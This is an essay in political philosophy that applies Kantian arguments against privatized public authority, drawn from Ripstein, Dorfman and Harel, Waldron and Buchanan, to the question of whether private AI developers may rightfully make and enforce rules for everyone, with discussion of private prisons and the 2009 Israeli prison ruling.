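# Kantian Arguments Against Privatized Public Authority and Private AI Developers

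## Control, authority and the natural duty of justice

Political philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant argue that some powers over other people belong only to public institutions. On this view, a private person or firm has no right to those powers, even if it is wiser, kinder and better organized than the government. The main recent versions of the argument come from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, and the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli. Most of the debate has concerned prisons, welfare and war. The debate bears on artificial intelligence because private companies ("developers") build and control the most advanced AI models, and other people increasingly depend on their decisions.

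*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes a small number of private firms as effectively writing the rules of a new constitution for American life. In the same year, a contributor to Just Security observed that the US government had come to depend on an AI company with which it was openly at odds. If a private company does control AI on which everyone depends, does that control give it any right to decide for everyone?

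Control alone seems a poor basis for such a right. A man with the only key to a town's reservoir controls the water, but nobody thinks the key makes him the water authority. A better argument starts from competence. *Big Tech's War on Democracy*, an article in Compact critical of the industry, attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, the view that the company knows best what its models can do and is therefore in a unique position to act in the interest of the American people. The paraphrase is hostile, but the inference from knowing best to deciding for others is natural and deserves an answer that does not depend on the company being greedy or careless.

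### Control and authority

A de facto controller is someone who controls a thing that matters to everyone, whether or not they have a right to decide about it for everyone. Even without that right, they may be morally permitted to do particular things. If a man with the key to a reservoir learns that the water is poisoned, he may shut the valve, and probably must. It does not follow that he may set next year's water rates, or that his neighbors wrong him if they dig a well.

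Legitimacy and authority involve more than control. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, defines wielding political power as attempting to hold a monopoly, within some jurisdiction, on making, applying and enforcing laws. Those who wield it are legitimate, in his terms, if they are morally justified in doing so. Political authority adds a right to be obeyed, so people who disobey wrong someone, either the government or, on another account, their fellow citizens, in whose name the government acts.

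Buchanan also separates both ideas from what he calls authoritativeness. A car mechanic is authoritative about cars, so her telling you to replace the brakes is itself a good reason to replace them, though she has no right to make you do it. Buchanan does not discuss AI, but his distinction answers the crude form of the argument from competence. A developer's superior knowledge of its models may give everyone excellent reason to listen to it, but that knowledge does not by itself oblige anyone to obey.

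Philosophers do not use these words uniformly. *Authority and Coercion*, by Ripstein, reports that A. John Simmons reserves "legitimacy" for the authorization to enforce demands by coercion, and "justification" for a defense of the demands themselves. The distinction is real whatever the labels, since almost nobody believes that people may be forced to do everything they ought to do. For developers, the status worth arguing about is public authority, which is a right to decide what others may, must or must not do, and to enforce those decisions, in the name of everyone bound by them. This is more than legitimacy in Buchanan's sense, because it includes acting in the name of the people bound.

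### The natural duty of justice

Nobody has agreed to be ruled by a company, though its users may have accepted some terms of service. The same objection applies to states, since hardly anyone has agreed to be governed by theirs. Many philosophers have therefore stopped treating consent as the basis of political obligation. One leading alternative is the natural duty of justice, which requires everyone, whether or not they have agreed to it, to support just institutions and help bring them about.

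The standard statement of the natural duty of justice comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971). People must comply with and do their share in just institutions that exist and apply to them, and must help to establish just arrangements where none yet exist, at least when the burden on them is small. Rawls contrasts natural duties with obligations, which we take on by voluntary acts such as making a promise or running for office. Cruelty is wrong whether or not we have promised not to be cruel, and Rawls thinks that our tie to a just constitution likewise doesn't depend on a voluntary act. He concludes that ordinary citizens have no political obligation in the strict sense.

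Rawls argues that people in his "original position", an imagined fair situation for agreeing on the terms of social life, would not make a just constitution binding only on those who had voluntarily accepted its benefits. Such a condition may seem friendlier to liberty, but he argues that they would gain nothing from it, because the principles they have already chosen for institutions guarantee equal liberties. They would also lose some stability, since citizens would wonder which of their neighbors the constitution bound, and the state would have to rely more on force.

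All this assumes that we know which institutions "apply to us", a phrase Simmons challenged. Insurgents can appoint officials and pass laws for a whole population. Do their laws apply to everyone if they are just? In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, Waldron (1993) tried to answer both Simmons and the related objection that a duty to support just institutions in general cannot explain why a New Zealander owes anything special to New Zealand.

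Borrowing from Kant, Waldron argues in reply that neighbors, whose claims are bound to collide, must quickly settle on common institutions, and that these institutions may concentrate on doing justice among them. An institution's insiders, the people whose claims it exists to settle, must accept its rulings, while outsiders need only refrain from undermining it. In 1985 French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, and French officials then obstructed New Zealand's criminal process. Waldron thinks that only a natural duty explains why the obstruction was wrong, since the French had never consented to New Zealand's laws or lived under them.

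To be the institution that insiders must accept, an organization has to meet three conditions. It must be just, both in how it operates and in the principles it applies. It must be effective, since nobody has to support an institution that is bound to fail. And there must be some reason to recognize it over its rivals, which is all Waldron means by "legitimacy". This last condition can be easy to meet. Rival schemes of justice in one territory lead to fighting and confusion, so anything that distinguishes one contender may be reason enough to choose it. Popular support is enough, and the fact that an organization is dominant and unchallenged may be too.

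Waldron says that defenders of natural duty must at some point accept that an organization can simply impose itself on us, morally, in this way, and stop treating this as an objection.

Waldron even applies his answer to a private body. Simmons had imagined an "Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers", founded by some people in Montana, which treats its members with perfect fairness and mails him a request for dues. Simmons thinks he need not pay. Waldron agrees, but for a different reason: helping philosophers is nice, but justice does not require it. He then imagines that the Montanans set up an institute for the homeless instead. The homeless are entitled to more than the state gives them, the institute is effective, and no other organization proposes to deal justly with the problem. In that case, he suggests, perhaps we would have to send a check for whatever amount the institute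 determined. Waldron finds this uncomfortable, and wonders whether the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice.

An AI developer might borrow Waldron's reasoning, though he was not writing about technology companies. The developer could argue that justice requires protecting people from catastrophic misuse of AI, that it can provide this protection, that no public body currently does, and that nobody else is better placed to do so. It could then conclude that everyone should accept its rules.

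The borrowed argument has at least two weak points on Waldron's own terms. First, he notes that justice also covers the distribution of political power, and most of us think an institution is just in this respect only if it settles disagreements by some form of voting among those subject to it. A developer that made rules for everyone by itself could fail this test however good its rules were. Second, the argument supports only a contribution to the homeless institute, which is much less than a general power to command and enforce, and Waldron says only that we "might" owe that contribution.

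Some critics also doubt the foundation of natural duty views. Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, argues that Rawls's own premises fit better with a principle of fairness, which ties political obligation to the benefits people receive from a cooperative scheme. Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, targets the duty to further just arrangements that do not yet exist. Many writers use this duty to move from what justice demands of institutions to what individuals must do when those institutions are missing or unjust, and she argues that it cannot support that inference. Her objection matters for AI, where the relevant institutions often do not exist yet.

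### Does it matter who decides?

The instrumental version of the natural duty view holds that competence and just results can make a power-holder legitimate. On this view, the duty is to support whatever secures justice, so political power is a job, and the question is who does it best. Buchanan supplies most of the ideas needed to build this view.

He starts from a stronger duty than Rawls's, a limited obligation to help ensure that all persons have access to institutions that protect their basic human rights. He argues that this duty follows from equal concern and respect for persons, and that no one has a right against being coerced to fulfill such a duty when coercion is necessary. Fulfilling the duty requires somebody to make, apply and enforce laws, so the people who do this do not wrong anyone merely by using coercion. They are legitimate if they do a credible job of protecting everyone's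 most basic rights, respect those rights while doing so, and did not come to power by wrongly deposing a legitimate predecessor.

A company could in principle satisfy all of these conditions, but Buchanan adds another. He asks why, if we are all equals, some of us should get to make and enforce law for the rest. Because a democratic choice of who rules partly answers that question and good results do not, Buchanan holds that legitimacy requires democratic authorization wherever it is possible. He corrects Waldron on this point. Standing out from one's rivals may be enough to legitimate a ruler when a state has collapsed and no vote can be held, but not where the means for democratic authorization exist.

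Buchanan says that the democratic condition needs one of two assumptions. Either democracy can protect everyone's basic interests, so that insisting on an equal say does not weaken that protection, or an equal say matters so much that we should insist on it even where another system would protect those interests better. He relies on the first, milder assumption and concedes that the second is harder to defend. That is reasonable if the alternative to democracy is an ordinary dictator. But if the alternative is a company with very capable AI and a record of protecting people better than their elected governments have, Buchanan would have to defend the second assumption.

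Kantians can object to private authority without evidence of how it has performed. For Ripstein, freedom is independence, which means not being subject to another person's choice. A slave with a kind master may have a wide range of options and a pleasant life, but he is still unfree because every option remains at the master's discretion. Valentini's *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, which criticizes this view, explains that it takes justice to concern how people stand towards one another rather than the benefits and harms that befall them. A shopkeeper who loses his customers to a cheaper shop next door is worse off but has not been wronged. The well-treated slave suffers the paradigm case of injustice, even if he is better off than many free people.

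Waldron and Ripstein both draw on Kant's claim that even good people need public law, but they emphasize different reasons for it. Waldron stresses that people who act on their own views of justice will come into conflict, which brings violence and anxiety. A sufficiently competent company might prevent that. Ripstein argues that without public institutions arbitrary individual force prevails, even if people act in good faith. Competence does not obviously solve this problem, because a company that kept perfect peace would still be subjecting everyone to its own choices. Justice therefore depends partly on who decides, and the Kantian duty of justice is a duty to live in what Kant called a rightful condition, under public institutions that make, apply and enforce law for all.

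Kantians reject what Dorfman and Harel call the interchangeability assumption, the view that public and private bodies can, in principle, always perform the same functions, and that the choice between them should depend on who is more capable. In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a skeptical review of work by Dorfman and Harel and by Cordelli, Volokh (2026) connects this assumption with John Locke, whose followers hold that liberty exists independently of the state and that the state is a tool for protecting it. American prison law reflects a similar view. Inmates of private prisons have the same constitutional rights as inmates of public ones, and once courts have ensured this, they take little further interest in who runs the prison.

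Most arguments about privatization, including those against it, compare how well public and private bodies perform, as Dorfman and Harel (2015) complain in *Against Privatization as Such*. Volokh explains why this is a precarious way to oppose privatization. After a failure, a privatizer can write a better contract, hire better monitors and try again. An objection that survives these improvements has to hold even when the private body performs as well as the public one, or better. Volokh thinks that both books fail this demanding test. It is also the right test for developers, since the hard case is a company that is good at the job.

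Kantians can reject interchangeability for some functions while accepting that private parties may perform others, such as baking bread. They need to show that some functions are different, and explain why.

### Three statuses for a developer

A developer could be merely a private owner with private rights. It owns or rents its computers, holds rights in its models, and makes contracts with its customers. Such rights affect people who never agreed to them, as when a landowner decides who may cross her land. Volokh reports that Dorfman and Harel see no claim to sovereignty in this, because the landowner does not purport to act in the name of all on a matter common to all. Volokh is less sure of this distinction, since owners can exclude people only because the law lets them, sometimes by force, and one might describe the whole system of private property as privatized force. If the distinction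 does hold, a developer with this status may decide about its own property within the law, but it has no standing to decide what is good for everyone and hold others to it.

A developer might instead hold public authority in its own right. It would then be entitled to decide what other people may, must or must not do, and to enforce those decisions, even though no public body had given it that task. Its entitlement would have to rest on something else, such as its competence, its results, or the lack of anyone better. Waldron's homeless institute is the closest model in the natural duty literature, but it is a limited one.

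Alternatively, a developer might be an agent of public institutions, a firm whose acts count as the public's own because of how it is authorized, guided and corrected. Buchanan touches on a similar idea when he discusses prison administrators, who make and enforce rules within their prisons. He says the state delegates this power to them, and they act as its agents "or at least with the state's permission". For a company, acting as the state's agent is different from acting with its permission, because the state does not itself do everything it permits. A company licensed to sell a model still acts for itself, whereas an agent's decisions are supposed to be the public's.

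One company could have different statuses for different decisions. It might set its prices as an owner but carry out a safety test as a regulator's agent. The two versions of the natural duty disagree most sharply about whether a company could ever hold authority of its own. On the instrumental version, a developer could gain that authority by doing the job well enough, at least where democratic authorization could not be obtained. The Kantian version denies that good performance can confer authority, and whether that is true depends on Ripstein's argument that no private will can bind everyone.

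## Ripstein's argument that no private will can bind everyone

A judge can order a man to move his fence, and a tax office can take part of his salary, but the officials involved could do neither as private citizens. How can an institution staffed by ordinary, fallible people have rights over him that none of them has? Ripstein (2009) calls this the basic question of political authority in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, his reconstruction of Kant's *Doctrine of Right*. He approaches it through the seemingly smaller question of how anyone comes to own anything.

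### Independence and the first owner

Kantian freedom, or independence, is different from being well off. A shopkeeper who loses his customers to a cheaper rival suffers a loss but is not wronged. Ripstein gives an example of the reverse, in which somebody ties a balloon to a sleeping man's toe and removes it before he wakes. This does the man no harm, but it wrongs him because someone has used his body for a purpose he did not choose.

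Kant calls this right over one's own body innate because everyone has it without doing anything to get it. It also protects an apple in someone's hand, because nobody can snatch the apple without interfering with the hand, but it does not protect an apple left on a wall. Kant thinks that we must nevertheless be able to own things we are not holding. Otherwise useful objects would be off limits, or each of us could use them only when it suited everyone else. For the same reason, a person must be able to become the first owner of something by acting alone, without first getting everyone else's consent.

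When a woman takes control of an unowned field and puts up a sign, everyone else acquires a duty to keep off it, even when she is away and even if they never agreed to it. People already had a duty not to push her aside while she stood there. The duty to keep off the field in her absence is new, and the puzzle is that she seems to have created it by herself.

Locke treats property as an extension of the owner's person, and requires her to leave "enough and as good" for others. Ripstein replies that this requirement limits how heavy the new duty may be, but does not explain how she could impose one at all. The long-run benefit of private property to everybody does not entitle her to impose it either, since nobody may force another person into an arrangement just because that person would gain from it. An ancient agreement to divide up the earth would bind only the people who made it, unless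 they already had authority over their descendants.

Ripstein's point about benefits is the Kantian reason for denying that good results could give a company authority, though he does not write about AI developers.

### The argument in steps

Set out in numbered steps, the argument of the sixth and seventh chapters of *Force and Freedom* runs roughly as follows.

1. Everyone has an innate right to independence, limited only by the same right in everyone else.
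2. People must be able to have rights to things outside their own bodies, including things they are not holding.
3. Such rights bind others, so someone has to create them, enforce them and decide how they apply in a dispute.
4. A private person who does any of this on her own initiative has only a unilateral will, and others have no duty to go along with it. If they did, they would be subject to her choice.
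5. These rights can therefore bind everyone only through an omnilateral will, which decides in the name of all, including those who lose by the decision.
6. Private people cannot create an omnilateral will by pooling their powers, because none of them has the power to bind outsiders in the first place.
7. Public institutions can supply one, provided that they make, enforce and apply law through offices whose powers the law defines and whose holders act for public purposes.
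8. So no private will can bind everyone, and people who cannot avoid one another may force each other to live under public institutions.

Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, and most of these steps rest on a few pages. At 6:263 he holds that a unilateral will is not a law for anyone else. At 6:256 he says that only a "collective general (common) and powerful will" can assure people that others will respect what is theirs, and that people may compel those with whom they have such disputes to join them under a civil constitution. He contrasts voluntary societies with public law at 6:306 and describes the wrong of staying outside public law at 6:307. At 6:312 he claims that all this holds "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be."

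### What is missing without public law

In the Kantian tradition, a "state of nature" is life without public institutions. Ripstein finds three defects in it, and claiming a field illustrates the one he calls unilateral choice. A legislature has to settle whether taking control of land makes it one's own, and what counts as taking control, because no private person is entitled to decide these questions for everyone. Holding an apple clearly counts as controlling it, but control of an acre is harder to define because nobody can hold one.

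Even if this problem were solved and everyone knew exactly who owned what, a farmer would have no duty of justice to keep off his neighbor's land without some assurance that the neighbor would keep off his. If he kept off anyway, he would be letting the neighbor treat his land as available for the neighbor's own purposes. Ripstein argues that nobody can have an enforceable duty to serve another person's purposes on such terms. This is a moral claim, whereas Hobbes worried that nobody wants to perform his side of a bargain first and be taken advantage of.

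The remedy for this lack of assurance is an executive that enforces everyone's rights. It must make sure that the victim of a trespass gets the thing back, or its value, though it doesn't have to prevent every trespass. This is because a right survives its violation, just as someone who misses a noon appointment should still turn up at a quarter past.

Someone also has to apply rights to particular cases. Two neighbors may agree on every principle of property and still disagree in good faith about where their boundary runs, and merchants may disagree about whether an acceptance takes effect when the letter is sent or when it arrives. More rules will not settle every case, since someone has to apply those rules too. If one neighbor's judgment prevailed, the extent of the other's rights would depend on it. There must therefore be a court, whose decision is final because it has the authority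 to decide for everyone, even though it can make mistakes.

This argument does not assume that people are greedy, biased or stupid. Hobbes and Locke mostly blamed such failings for the troubles of a state of nature, so on their accounts better people would need less government. If Ripstein's neighbors were saints, they would fight less and might agree about nearly everything, but as far as their rights are concerned that agreement would be a coincidence, and each would enjoy his land only because the others chose to let him. The same problem arises even in self-defense. Two people may each sincerely take the other for the attacker, and without a court there is no answer beyond what seems right to each of them. Kant says that people who feud in this condition "do each other no wrong", but that they do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to remain in it.

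The three remedies also depend on one another. Without a legislature, an executive and a court would just be officials doing as they chose. On Ripstein's reading, Kant separates the powers because people who can rewrite a rule to suit the dispute they are deciding are not applying law to it at all, whereas Montesquieu wanted to divide power to prevent its abuse.

### Why people cannot do this privately

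A private association cannot bind strangers, even if its members agree on rules, hire guards and appoint an arbitrator. Kant accepts that such societies can be compatible with rights, but an association has only the powers that its members give it, and they can give only what they have. No member had the power to bind a stranger, so the association doesn't have it either. Its members may also leave when their purposes change, much as states may leave an alliance.

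By the same reasoning, if the leading AI developers agreed never to release a certain kind of model, their contract would bind only one another. A newcomer who had not signed it would not breach any duty to them by releasing such a model, though the release might be very wrong for other reasons.

Locke's followers would resist this step because they believe that individuals in a state of nature already have a right to enforce justice, which they can transfer to a government. If so, a private firm might in principle gain authority by collecting enough of these rights. Much of the disagreement about private authority is over whether individuals have any such right to transfer. Ripstein denies that they do. In his view, private people have enforceable rights to things only where public institutions exist, so those institutions cannot have got their powers by transfer from private people.

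### Simmons's counterexamples

A. John Simmons argues against Kant by pointing out that people change one another's situations all the time without asking, and usually nobody objects. For example, someone might buy a rare stamp that many others were saving up for, take over a public tennis court to practice a serve, rush to patent an invention before a rival does, or lead a party of children along a trail that other walkers use for solitude. Simmons does not think any of these is very different from fencing an unowned field.

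Ripstein replies by separating people's circumstances from their entitlements. A person's entitlements are her rights, duties and powers toward others. Her circumstances include everything else about her situation, such as her options and prospects. The buyer of the stamp disappoints other collectors, but they already had a duty to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to the previous owner, and they can still try to buy it. The walkers lose their quiet but acquire no new duty.

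The tennis court and the patent do involve claims on others, but neither could exist in a state of nature. Public rules govern the use of a public court, so a player may keep others off it for a game but may not build a house there. An inventor has to register his invention with the patent office rather than with a friend, because the friend has no more power than he does to forbid everyone else to make similar things. So Simmons's examples either leave entitlements unchanged or rely on a public authority to change them.

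A follower of Locke can press the objection further by arguing that everyone may already have a general duty to leave alone whatever others have fairly acquired. The woman with the field would then only give that duty one more thing to apply to, so she too would have changed only circumstances. A Kantian might answer that this supposed duty is really a rule giving strangers the power to bind one another, and that somebody still has to explain its authority. The right to one's own body needs no such rule, since others must avoid bumping into a woman crossing a room wherever she is, and she exercises no power over them by moving.

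I am not sure this refutes Locke, who thought natural law could confer such powers without a legislature. Sorting Simmons's examples does not show that Locke was wrong. But Ripstein argues for the other two defects separately, so even if a private person could acquire the field, she would still lack the standing to enforce her claim against everyone or to set its boundaries.

The distinction protects much private power. For example, a developer that withdraws a popular model may disrupt millions of plans without changing anyone's entitlements. This protection has limits, since Ripstein also thinks a state must provide public roads so that landowners cannot decide who may meet whom.

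### Authorization and office

The woman can come to own the field, so a private act must somehow be able to bind other people. Ripstein's solution draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who noticed that some laws give people powers instead of forbidding things. The law of contracts and wills, for example, lets ordinary people act as legislators on a small scale. Similarly, a public rule made in everyone's name empowers each person to acquire things by taking control of them. When the woman uses that power she acts alone, but everyone has authorized the power, including the people she excludes. Ripstein calls her act "a unilateral exercise of an omnilateral power".

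The legislature may set aside land as a nature preserve or require owners to record their claims properly, but it may not forbid all acquisition, because people must be able to own things. If ownership already depends on public authorization, it cannot be the foundation of public authority. A developer therefore could not derive a right to make rules for everyone from its ownership of a model.

But legislators, police officers and judges have wills of their own, so Ripstein has to explain why a statute isn't simply the unilateral will of whoever voted for it. He answers with the idea of an office. The law defines what an official may do and for what purposes, and her acts are acts of the office only when she stays within those limits. Otherwise she acts as a private person. Ripstein argues that without a law prescribing the executive's powers, there would be no difference between an act of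 state and an official acting on her own initiative.

A judge might tell two friends over dinner where their boundary runs. This is only her opinion, and they may ignore it. If another pair of neighbors brings the same dispute to her court and she reaches the same conclusion, they have to move the fence, even if her reasoning at dinner was better.

In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein compares public officials to trustees, who manage other people's affairs and may not use their position for their own ends. Company offices are only partly like this. A treasurer may not spend the firm's money on herself, and her successor inherits the same duties. But the firm created her office for its own purposes, and even a firm that says it exists to benefit humanity chose that purpose itself. On Ripstein's view, an official who binds everyone needs a mandate from law made in everyone's name.

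### The circle of freedom

Valentini thinks the argument starts from a circular idea of independence. Independence means that nobody else decides how we use our own means. Our own means must be those we have a right to, not whatever we happen to control, since police officers who stop a thief do not violate his right to freedom. So we need to know what rights people have before we can tell whether they are independent, but we were supposed to work out those rights from independence.

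She finds the same circularity in Ripstein's example of the competing shopkeepers. The newcomer leaves his rival's freedom intact only if we already accept that free markets settle who is entitled to what, and some theories of justice deny this. The definition also has the odd implication that a justly imprisoned man has suffered no restriction of his freedom.

In *External Freedom and Kantian Legal Philosophy* (2025), Japa Pallikkathayil endorses two related objections from Kyla Ebels-Duggan. The first challenges the premise that ownership must be possible. A system in which people owned only their own bodies would take nothing that was already theirs, so it is unclear why it would make them less free. The second is that if state institutions decide who owns what, any division they enforce will apparently secure everyone's freedom.

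Ripstein (2012), in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy*, replies that the circle is only apparent and comes from misunderstanding what Kant means by a right. He says Kantian rights are partly indeterminate, but not in a way that damages the account. This fits his view of courts and legislatures, which would have much less to do if philosophy could work out everyone's rights in advance.

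The critics still have a good case that independence alone cannot generate a full list of rights, but this matters less for the question of private authority. If independence leaves the content of our rights partly open, somebody has more to decide, and a private person who decided it for everyone would claim a power over others that they lacked over her. The objection to her would then rest more explicitly on equality, which Kant includes in innate right and which means that nobody may bind others to more than they can bind him to in return. Pallikkathayil, for example, gives up the premise about ownership and still defends a Kantian argument for the state.

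### Is the omnilateral will just the state?

Ripstein argues that only public institutions can have an omnilateral will, but he treats it as a standard that governments can fail to meet. In *Force and Freedom*, he denies that Nazi Germany had such a will, since nobody could consent to giving up the innate right to freedom. He also argues that a state must support people in extreme need, who would otherwise depend entirely on the generosity of others. How far real democracies meet the standard of an omnilateral will is a further question.

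George Pavlakos goes further and argues in *External Freedom and Kantian Legal Philosophy* that the standard does not need a state at all. He reads Kant's basic principle of right, which requires each person's action to be compatible with everyone's freedom, as omnilateral from the outset. If several people share a room with one chair, they cannot all act independently on the rule "occupy chair", but they may be able to act on "occupy chair, unless occupied". Pavlakos also cites *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case about contaminated ginger beer that many regard as the beginning of modern negligence law. In his view, the manufacturer's duty of care arose from his relation to the woman who drank the ginger beer, and no earlier institutional rule had to create it.

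This conclusion would help a developer, which could claim to act on omnilateral principles without waiting for a government. But the chair is an easy case. If someone has left a coat on it and gone out, two considerate people may disagree about whether it is occupied, which is Ripstein's problem of application. The ginger beer case also needed judges, who split three to two. Pavlakos may be right that some duties of justice exist before any institution does, but it does not follow that a private party may decide for everyone what those duties require.

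### Why a dissenter is bound

Omnilateral authorization is given in everyone's name, but many people never gave it and some actively refuse. Ripstein says that even though these people have not consented, they cannot object to being forced to accept public procedures, because objecting would amount to claiming a right to use force against others unilaterally. For example, a man who wants to keep his land but rejects every court that might rule on its boundary wants his own judgment to bind his neighbors. They can reject his judgment on the same grounds on which he rejects the court's.

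The reply works well against somewho rejects public authority altogether while living among others and making claims against them. It applies less easily to a hermit who can avoid other people, but Kant addresses the duty to enter a rightful condition to those who cannot. The reply is also weaker against a dissenter who accepts that there must be a court but objects to this one, because she isn't demanding to be the judge in her own case. Ripstein has shown that she must accept some public authority, but she can reasonably ask for a further reason to accept the one she has.

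A company that makes rules for everyone cannot easily use the reply, because someone who rejects those rules may be willing to live under law and ask only that a legislature make it. Such a person claims no private right to use force against anyone.

In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein suggests that officials who make, apply and enforce law in a territory thereby unite its inhabitants into a people, for whom they then act. A harder case for his argument is a developer that gradually takes over all three tasks somewhere, keeps them properly separate and holds its staff to public purposes. The argument might then show only that the company had stopped being private. One Kantian reply is that whoever simply begins to make law for others claims a right that the others cannot have, so lawmaking power must belong to the citizens together. Unless he adds something like this, Ripstein has argued that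 authority must be public but has said rather little about what makes an official's act the public's own.

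## Dorfman and Harel's argument that only officials can act in citizens' name

Suppose a statute lists a prison guard's powers in detail and requires her to use them only for public purposes. Ripstein would say that she holds an office and that her acts within its limits are acts of the state. A legislature could write the same job description for a security company's employees. In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), Dorfman and Harel argued that those employees' acts would not be the state's, at least in prisons and in war. In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), they built the argument into a general theory of what makes an institution public.

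### Acting for people and acting in their name

According to Dorfman and Harel, public institutions can act in the name of the people they govern. A decision made in a citizen's name is in some sense her own, although someone else made it. This differs from acting for someone, as a parent does when choosing a child's school, and from acting on people, as a boss does when changing the staff's shifts, whether or not the change benefits them.

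Acting in citizens' name requires what Dorfman and Harel call perspectivism and attributability. Perspectivism means that officials must decide from the citizens' point of view, or at least consistently with it. Attributability means that the citizens must be answerable for the result. Nobody may blame or prosecute them for what their government does, but they must take some responsibility for it and cannot treat it as somebody else's affair. They are supposed to be responsible because the official reasons from their perspective, which makes the decision theirs. In Exodus someone asks Moses, "who made thee a prince and a judge over us?" Dorfman and Harel answer that where authority is legitimate, the "thee" is really "us".

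A woman may choose her own work, friends and religion and still live under laws that wise strangers made for her. She has private autonomy but lacks public autonomy, a controlling influence over her community's norms and policies. Dorfman and Harel think she is unfree because, in matters that concern everyone, she merely benefits from other people's decisions.

Because Dorfman and Harel object to comparing performance, they reject two familiar defenses of public institutions. The first is that governments supply things that markets undersupply, such as national security. The second is that officials are fiduciaries, who must loyally serve the interests of those in their care. But a private body might be more efficient, and the law could bind it to equally strict duties of loyalty. Ripstein also likens officials to trustees, but Dorfman and Harel think a trustee acts for us, which is different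 from acting in our name.

Dorfman and Harel don't claim that history supports their argument. The East India Company exercised sovereign powers. Until the later nineteenth century, private persons collected many taxes and private clubs and firms fought fires in the United States. Around 1800 the US federal government had no more than 4,000 civilian workers.

### Deference

Dorfman and Harel distinguish two ways of being faithful to a task, which Volokh describes in his review of the book. If the state asks a man to run a prison in the public interest, he shows fidelity by reason when he thinks hard about what the public interest requires and then does it. However well he does the job, his acts are his own because he acts on his own view. His acts are the state's only if he shows fidelity by deference, which means acting on the polity's view of the task instead.

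The 2013 article draws a related distinction between conforming to an order and executing it. If a court sentences a burglar to a month's confinement, and a neighbor who has read about the sentence locks him in a cellar for exactly a month, the burglar's treatment conforms to the court's order, but the state has not punished him. This case is easy because nobody asked the neighbor to do it. Dorfman and Harel also need to explain why the state's request would not be enough, even if the neighbor agreed and sincerely resolved to see the job as the state sees it.

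Dorfman and Harel answer that a private warden cannot adopt the state's perspective, because "there is no such ready-made perspective lying out there". The state's instructions nearly always leave gaps. A warden ordered to keep the peace must still decide whether a shouting match calls for solitary confinement, and for how long. If he asks himself what the state would want, he will rely on his own idea of what a sensible state would want, which is fidelity by reason again. A prison could not run if he referred every such decision to a minister.

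Dorfman and Harel argue that officials escape this difficulty by belonging to a shared practice. Officials must work out together what the public interest requires in their line of work, and each then defers to a shared view that she did not invent. Without this practice, each official would have to guess what to do whenever she had no instructions. The practice must also be integrative, meaning that politicians can guide it and change it, including its norms. If it were closed to politicians, it would be more like a guild, with a common view that belonged only to its members.

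People become officials by taking part in such a practice, regardless of their contracts. Volokh points out that guards in a thoroughly corrupt dictatorship, who use the law for their own benefit, would not count as public. Dorfman and Harel accept that a private firm's employees could in principle count as officials, though they call the case "fantastic".

Dorfman and Harel developed this account with prisons and armies in mind, but it also explains what might be missing when an AI developer carefully writes rules for everyone. The developer's staff may spend years working out a shared view of the public good, and that view may even be right. But if no politician can revise it, the company is showing fidelity by reason, and the rules are still the company's own.

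### Punishment and war

Deference matters most for inherently public goods, which Dorfman and Harel discuss in *Inherently Public Goods* (2024). Private entities cannot provide these goods even in principle. A private supplier would produce something different, not an inferior version of the same good, much as a stranger cannot apologize for what you did, however well he words it.

Dorfman and Harel's main example is punishment, which they take to be an act of condemnation by which a society tells a wrongdoer that he has done wrong. The condemnation has to come from the society whose law he broke, so whoever punishes him must act in that society's name. A contractor's guards act on their own judgment or their firm's. Even if they confine him for the right number of days in a clean cell, they do not condemn him on society's behalf. Since the condemnation is what justifies the use of force,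 the confinement is unjustified without it.

Dorfman and Harel's emphasis on discretion suggests a reply to a skeptic who says that the judge has already condemned the man and the prison only has to hold him. The people who run a prison decide every day how harsh the sentence will actually be, so they help determine what the condemnation amounts to.

Dorfman and Harel's other example is war. They argue that when a state fights in self-defense, every act of war must be attributable to the sovereign. They exclude wars whose purpose does not depend on any particular state, such as stopping a massacre abroad, which anyone might be entitled to fight. Their argument therefore does not rule out private rescue in an emergency, but a rescuer who relies on this exception cannot also claim to act in everyone's name.

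Dorfman and Harel don't give a complete list of inherently public goods, and say that we must examine each candidate separately, though a footnote suggests that only a state can create new kinds of property right. Their argument is therefore only as strong as their account of each good. Volokh notes that on the standard economic view of law, punishment exists to encourage desirable behavior, and the choice between public and private enforcers is a matter of convenience. Someone who thinks prisons exist to rehabilitate people could likewise say that a private prison with a better record supplies more of the good. The argument from condemnation gives people who hold either view little reason to oppose privatization.

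### The Israeli prison ruling

In 2004 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law authorizing a company to build and run a single prison. A law school's human rights division, a retired major-general and a serving prisoner asked the courts to strike the law down. The Israeli Supreme Court gave its judgment in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009).

In the pleadings summarized by the Israeli Supreme Court, the government described the prison as a pilot that would cost 20 to 25 percent less than a public prison of similar standard and relieve a serious shortage of prison places. State inspectors would work inside it, and inmates could petition the courts as in any other prison. The company's governor would lack some of the most dangerous powers of a public governor, and the state could take the prison back if the company breached its permit. The company added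 that nobody had produced evidence that inmates would fare worse.

The court struck the law down by eight votes to one. Seven of the eight doubted that they could annul a statute because of abuses that might never happen. They held instead that handing a company the power to imprison people was itself a violation of inmates' rights. They reasoned that only an essential public interest can justify taking away someone's liberty, so it matters whether the body doing so is pursuing that interest or mainly a private one. A private prison therefore infringed inmates' liberty more than imprisonment alone would. Six of the seven also found a violation of human dignity, because inmates became a means to the company's profit, while Justice Grunis reserved judgment on that point. The majority concluded that the extra harm to inmates' rights was out of proportion to the money the state hoped to save.

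Justice Procaccia joined the result but emphasized that the moral authority to imprison people depends on entrusting it to organs of the state, which represent the people. She thought the law's main purpose was to improve conditions for inmates, but that even this purpose could not outweigh the danger to their core rights. Justice Levy dissented, arguing that the state had only exchanged its powers for powers of supervision and that the court should have let the experiment run before judging it.

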